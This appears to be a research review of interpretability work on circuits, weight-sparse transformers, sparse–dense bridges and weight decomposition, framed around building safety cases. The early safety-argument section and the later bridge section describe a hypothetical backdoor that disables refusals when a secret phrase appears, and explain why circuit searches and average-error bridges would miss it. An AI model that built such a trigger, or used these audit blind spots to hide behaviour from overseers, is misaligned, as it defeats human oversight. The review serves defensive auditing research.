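Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations of a model may be acceptable if the purpose is to predict or control it. The explanations must then also agree on new inputs. The pronoun circuits disagreed on new inputs, although all of them passed the tests on the data used to find them.

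### What a circuit adds to a safety argument

Suppose a developer finds a circuit for refusing harmful requests, and ablating it stops the refusals while ablating random parts of the network does not. If replacing the circuit's activations with those from harmless requests also stops the refusals, the circuit probably carries information about harm. The developer then has good reason to believe that refusals on the tested prompts depend on the circuit, and could check it first after compressing the model.

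The same circuit guarantees nothing about the parts left out. Suppose the model also contains a unit that is inactive until a secret phrase appears, and then blocks the refusal. The phrase never occurs in the reference data, so the unit's average activation is zero and mean ablation changes nothing. Because the search penalizes every node it keeps, it will drop this one. The circuit then reproduces every refusal in the test set. But when someone uses the phrase, the circuit still refuses, while the full model complies.

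Removing a circuit for a harmful ability does not prove that the ability is gone. In GPT-2, some attention heads contribute little to the name task until researchers ablate the main ones, and then take over. Chen and colleagues found three edges that together produced the right name 87 percent of the time. Deleting any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or more, so tests that remove one part at a time would have classed all three as unnecessary. Deleting any two lowered accuracy to about 31 percent.

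A developer who removes a circuit therefore has to test the network that remains, including whether brief fine-tuning brings the ability back. To rule out hidden behaviour by examining only the circuit, the developer would need a bound on how much the full model can differ from the circuit, and that bound would have to cover inputs containing the secret phrase.

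## Language models trained to be sparse, and attempts to link them to dense ones

Circuits cut out of ordinary language models are hard to read, and several different ones can pass the same test. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which a person can trace. These models take far too much compute to run for what they can do, so their circuits matter for safety mainly if they also help us understand dense models.

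### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, they lowered the share of weights they kept, reaching about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Unlike a pruned weight, a weight set to zero still receives updates, so it can return if an update makes it large enough to keep.

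Gao and colleagues measured how readable the models were by writing 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, the model must choose between `.add` and `+=` after a variable, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they learned a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer, with the rest of the model mean-ablated. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

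Setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Extra parameters therefore help even when almost all of them end up at zero, presumably because there are more possible positions for the few connections that remain. So far the method has produced readable circuits only in models with up to tens of millions of nonzero weights.

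### A circuit that closes strings

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works in two steps:

1. An early layer computes two signals at the opening mark. The detector is positive for either kind of mark. The type signal is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the detector to decide where to attend and copies the type signal from there to the end of the string. A positive value favours a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

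With made-up numbers, suppose the detector gives the opening mark an attention score of 5 and each of ten other tokens a score of 0. The head's weight on the opening mark is then e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or about 0.94. If the type signal is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs +0.94 or −0.94.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of those connections are not used in this task. Some nodes also have other meanings elsewhere in the training data. When Gao and colleagues treated the head's query as a constant across all of that data, the loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. This simplification therefore misses a little under a fifth of the head's contribution.

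### An attack that also fooled dense models

Another task is to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all preceding tokens, and the size of the average represents the nesting depth. A second head compares that average with a threshold.

The average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of open brackets. Suppose the model closes two brackets when the average is above 0.15 and one when it is below. A nested list with two open brackets among 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly closes two. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one. An unmatched bracket in a comment causes the opposite error. A flat list with one open bracket among 10 tokens averages 0.1, but with the comment it might have two among 12, or 0.17,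 and the model would close two.

Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit, and both occurred in the complete sparse model. The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar capability.

This is their best evidence that sparse and dense models share a mechanism, because the prediction came from the sparse circuit alone, but it is still indirect. Attention always computes a weighted average, so a dense model could track brackets quite differently and still lose count in a long list. Long nested lists may also be rare in the training data, which could cause the same error. A stronger test would be to look inside the dense model for a signal that shrinks as the list grows, then check whether boosting that signal restores the right answer.

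Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models predict the same tokens poorly. The correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random seeds. This similarity in behaviour is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Bridges between a sparse model and a dense one

Gao and colleagues also tried to link a sparse model to a particular dense model that was already trained. They trained the sparse model with a bridge to the dense one before every attention layer and every MLP (the other main kind of layer in a transformer). Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

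Besides learning to predict code, the sparse model and the bridges had to meet three targets:

1. The encoder's output should match the sparse model's activations, and the decoder's output should match the dense model's.
2. If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model takes over from the encoded activations, the final prediction should match the dense model's.
3. If the sparse model runs first and the dense model takes over from the decoded activations, the prediction should match too.

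A four-layer transformer has eight such sublayers (four attention layers and four MLPs), so there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to mix the two models. Training covers only the mixtures that switch from one model to the other once.

Gao and colleagues then used bridges to change a dense model's behaviour. In the first test, they gave the model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They calculated how much the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type would change if the mark were single, translated that change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply.

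The second test paired the same dense model with a different sparse one. A line that starts with `while True` should end in a colon, and one that starts with `return True` should not. Changing the corresponding signal made a colon more likely after `return True`, but the effect was clearly weaker.

These tests show that the dense model's output depends on a direction that the researchers found by reading a sparse circuit, but not that the dense model computes that direction in the same way. The third training target also makes success less surprising, because it already requires the dense model to give the right predictions from decoded sparse activations. The evidence comes from two signals that the researchers picked by hand.

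### Exact and approximate bridges

Suppose the bridges were exact for every input in some set. Decoding the sparse model's final activations and applying the dense model's output layer would then give exactly the dense model's output. Anything proved about the outputs of this combined system on those inputs would also hold for the dense model. Researchers could also replace any dense sublayer with its sparse counterpart, placed between an encoder and a decoder, without changing the result.

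Even exact bridges would match the models only at the boundaries between sublayers. Within an attention layer, the dense model might use twelve heads for what the sparse model does with one. Claims about which information is present at each stage would carry over to the dense model, but not claims about which head supplies it.

In practice, bridges between sparse and dense models are approximate and are trained on average error, so they can miss a response to a secret phrase, just as a circuit can. If the phrase occurs in one text out of a million and the mixed model's loss on that text is 10 units higher, the average loss rises by only 0.00001. Gao and colleagues give no bound on the remaining error that would rule this out.

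### The cost, and the hope for safety cases

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Part of this is an engineering problem, but graphics processors work on solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights waste most of each block. Gao and colleagues think sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones. Their companion post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to pretrain a new model as a downside they accept in return for clean circuits.

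Gao and colleagues see two ways to make the method useful for the most capable models. One is to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for motifs, small patterns of computation that recur in models of every kind. Researchers would then know what to look for in a larger model. The other is to train a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception, refusal or goal-seeking. They suggest that this could be a valuable tool for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy.

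Such an argument has two steps. The circuit has to describe the sparse model, and the sparse model has to describe the dense one.

Drori found problems with the first step, although the main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and some did on the third. But some circuits misrepresented the sparse model they came from. In one pronoun task, a head in the complete model attends strongly to the person's name, while the same head in the circuit attends equally to every word. The circuit still gets the right answer because it keeps only signals that are strong on names. Another node responds to male names in the complete model and to female names in the circuit.

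Drori blames the circuit-extraction method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori also set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which the removed nodes take values from other inputs.

### How many components sparse and dense models share

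The second step should be easiest when the sparse model starts out as the dense one. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) made the attention in trained models sparse but left the weights dense. They added a gate to every attention edge (a link from one token to another within a head) and trained the model to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss under a limit. GPT-2 then used 0.22 percent of its edges, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo, with 7 billion parameters, used 0.44 percent.

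Circuits were much smaller in the sparse model. Draye and colleagues needed 61 attention heads to explain 90 percent of the original GPT-2's preference for the right letter in a copying task, but only 9 in the sparse version. Anyone who used the sparse circuit to identify the heads in the original one would have missed at least 52 of the 61.

On two other tasks, the most important heads in the two models overlapped by about 40 to 50 percent. This is hard to interpret without a random baseline, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how many heads are selected. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two random selections of 20 would overlap by about 14 percent, and two of 61 by about 42 percent. For individual attention edges, the overlap was 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues conclude that sparse training reorganizes the computation,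 and they regard this as the purpose of the method.

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) studied models trained separately at each level of sparsity. The models had 416 million parameters and learned to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Four tasks needed a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, and five combined rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r". Sheng and Fu generated the proofs themselves, so they knew which rules each task required.

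They compared circuits from a dense model and a model with 75 percent of its weights set to zero, using the ten highest-scoring items from each. Overlap is the number of items on both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists.

| What the lists contain | Overlap | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, ties broken by head number | 0.666 | – |
| Attention heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | – |
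| Groups of similar connections | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| Attention heads, scored by a method without ties | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The top row corresponds to about eight shared heads out of ten, but most of this overlap came from how the software ordered ties, so it isn't strong evidence of a common circuit. Many heads had equal scores, and the software listed tied heads in numerical order for both models. When ties were broken at random, the lists shared about 0.5 heads on average.

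The models could still have something in common despite the low figures. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit from the same model twice, the two groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77 in the sparse model. A measure that barely separates repeated extractions from random selections could easily miss a real similarity between two models. At other levels of sparsity, overlap with the dense model did exceed the random average.

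### Circuits for combined skills

Another of Sheng and Fu's results is relevant to the plan to train sparse models on narrow sets of inputs. Circuits for combined proofs contain nodes that appear in none of the circuits for the separate rules. Sheng and Fu call these bridge nodes, but they are unrelated to the bridges between models described above. Removing the bridge nodes from the sparse model lowered accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, depending on the task. Accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5 percent or higher.

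Someone who had studied only the single-rule circuits would have missed these nodes. Similarly, a sparse model trained only on refusals might lack whatever a dense model uses when a harmful request also involves translation or code.

Sheng and Fu also report that reinforcement learning improved combined proofs most in the models with the largest share of bridge nodes, but the evidence for this is thin. Of the two groups of models that stood out, the one that gained more (31 percentage points, against 25) had the smaller share of bridge nodes in its circuits (16 percent, against 34).

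### Shared motifs or reorganized computation

The findings on overlap and the bracket attack are compatible because two models can run the same algorithm on different components. Overlap measures which heads or connections the models share, while the attack depends on the algorithm they run. Sheng and Fu describe an example in which the dense and sparse models both pass information from an attention head to later MLP layers, but through different nodes.

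Both views therefore have some support. The evidence for shared motifs is one attack that transferred and a few qualitative resemblances. More measurements support reorganization, and the study by Draye and colleagues is especially strong evidence because their sparse models started from the dense models' weights. A sparse model's use of a particular head is little evidence that its dense relative uses the same head. It is more plausible that the dense model uses a similar algorithm, and researchers can test this as Gao and colleagues did, by working out where the algorithm should fail and trying those inputs on the dense model.

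### Reading individual weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether single weights have a recognizable use. They set one weight to zero, noted where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. For one weight, the rule was that it matters when the current word is `import` or `from`.

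They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. For a weight to pass, this had to undo at least 75 percent of the damage, restoring it everywhere else had to undo at most 25 percent, and the rule could apply to no more than half of the text. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed on one new sample of text, and the share that passed reliably across ten.

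| Model | One sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison, since they share a design and training text. Part of the gap between them arises because a single weight in a dense model usually has an effect too small to distinguish easily from noise. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. The result is mildly discouraging for linking sparse models to dense ones. If hardly any single weight in a dense model has a use that a short rule can describe, a finding about one weight in a sparse model has no counterpart in the dense model.

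### Taking a dense model's own weights apart

Researchers can avoid the second step of the argument by working on the dense model directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the ordinary MLP neurons of dense models give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to break activations into simpler features. If so, researchers can trace some circuits without a second model.

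Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones. This creates a layer of intermediate units, each with few inputs and outputs. For example, a four-by-four matrix of ones has 16 connections. A single intermediate unit that adds the four inputs and sends the sum to all four outputs produces the same result with 8.

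Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2. The loss was 3.90 at first and 3.44 after they fine-tuned the nonzero values. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but needed 2.9 billion tokens instead of 21 million. The method also worked on single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The saving is large, but the result is still a replacement for the original model. With three quarters of the connections removed, the product of the two sparse matrices approximated an original GPT-2 matrix with a relative error of 37 to 42 percent. Fine-tuning then changes the values again, much as retraining changes a pruned network. Yan and colleagues also score each circuit against the replacement it came from, so a high score doesn't establish that the original model works the same way. The difference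 between the old and new matrices is known exactly, so one could calculate a residual bound for it. With errors this large, the bound would probably be too loose to help.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original weights and splits each matrix into a sum of parts, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact. Each part responds to one direction in its input and produces output along one direction. The method trains the parts so that only a few matter on any given input. The model should then still work when any combination of the others is removed.

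An earlier version of the method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), removed supposedly unneeded parts at random. The new one has an adversary choose the removals that do the most damage. As a commenter on Drori's post explains, an ordinary circuit search with many nodes to remove can find removals whose errors happen to cancel and give the right answer. An adversary guards against this because it can put some of those nodes back, so that the errors no longer cancel.

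Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The parts they found in attention layers typically span several heads, which is another reason to expect little from comparing models head by head. They also used the parts to manually edit how the model predicts words for emotions.

The parts and the remainder add up to the dense model's own weights, so a mechanism that responds only to a secret phrase would still be somewhere in the sum, whereas a circuit search or a bridge could leave it out. The mechanism might well be in the remainder, because nothing in training favors isolating a mechanism that the training data never activates. Even then, auditors would know which weights they had not explained.

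The method has not yet worked well on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes a more scalable version but reports that the parts it finds in larger models are uninterpretable and poorly suited to editing.
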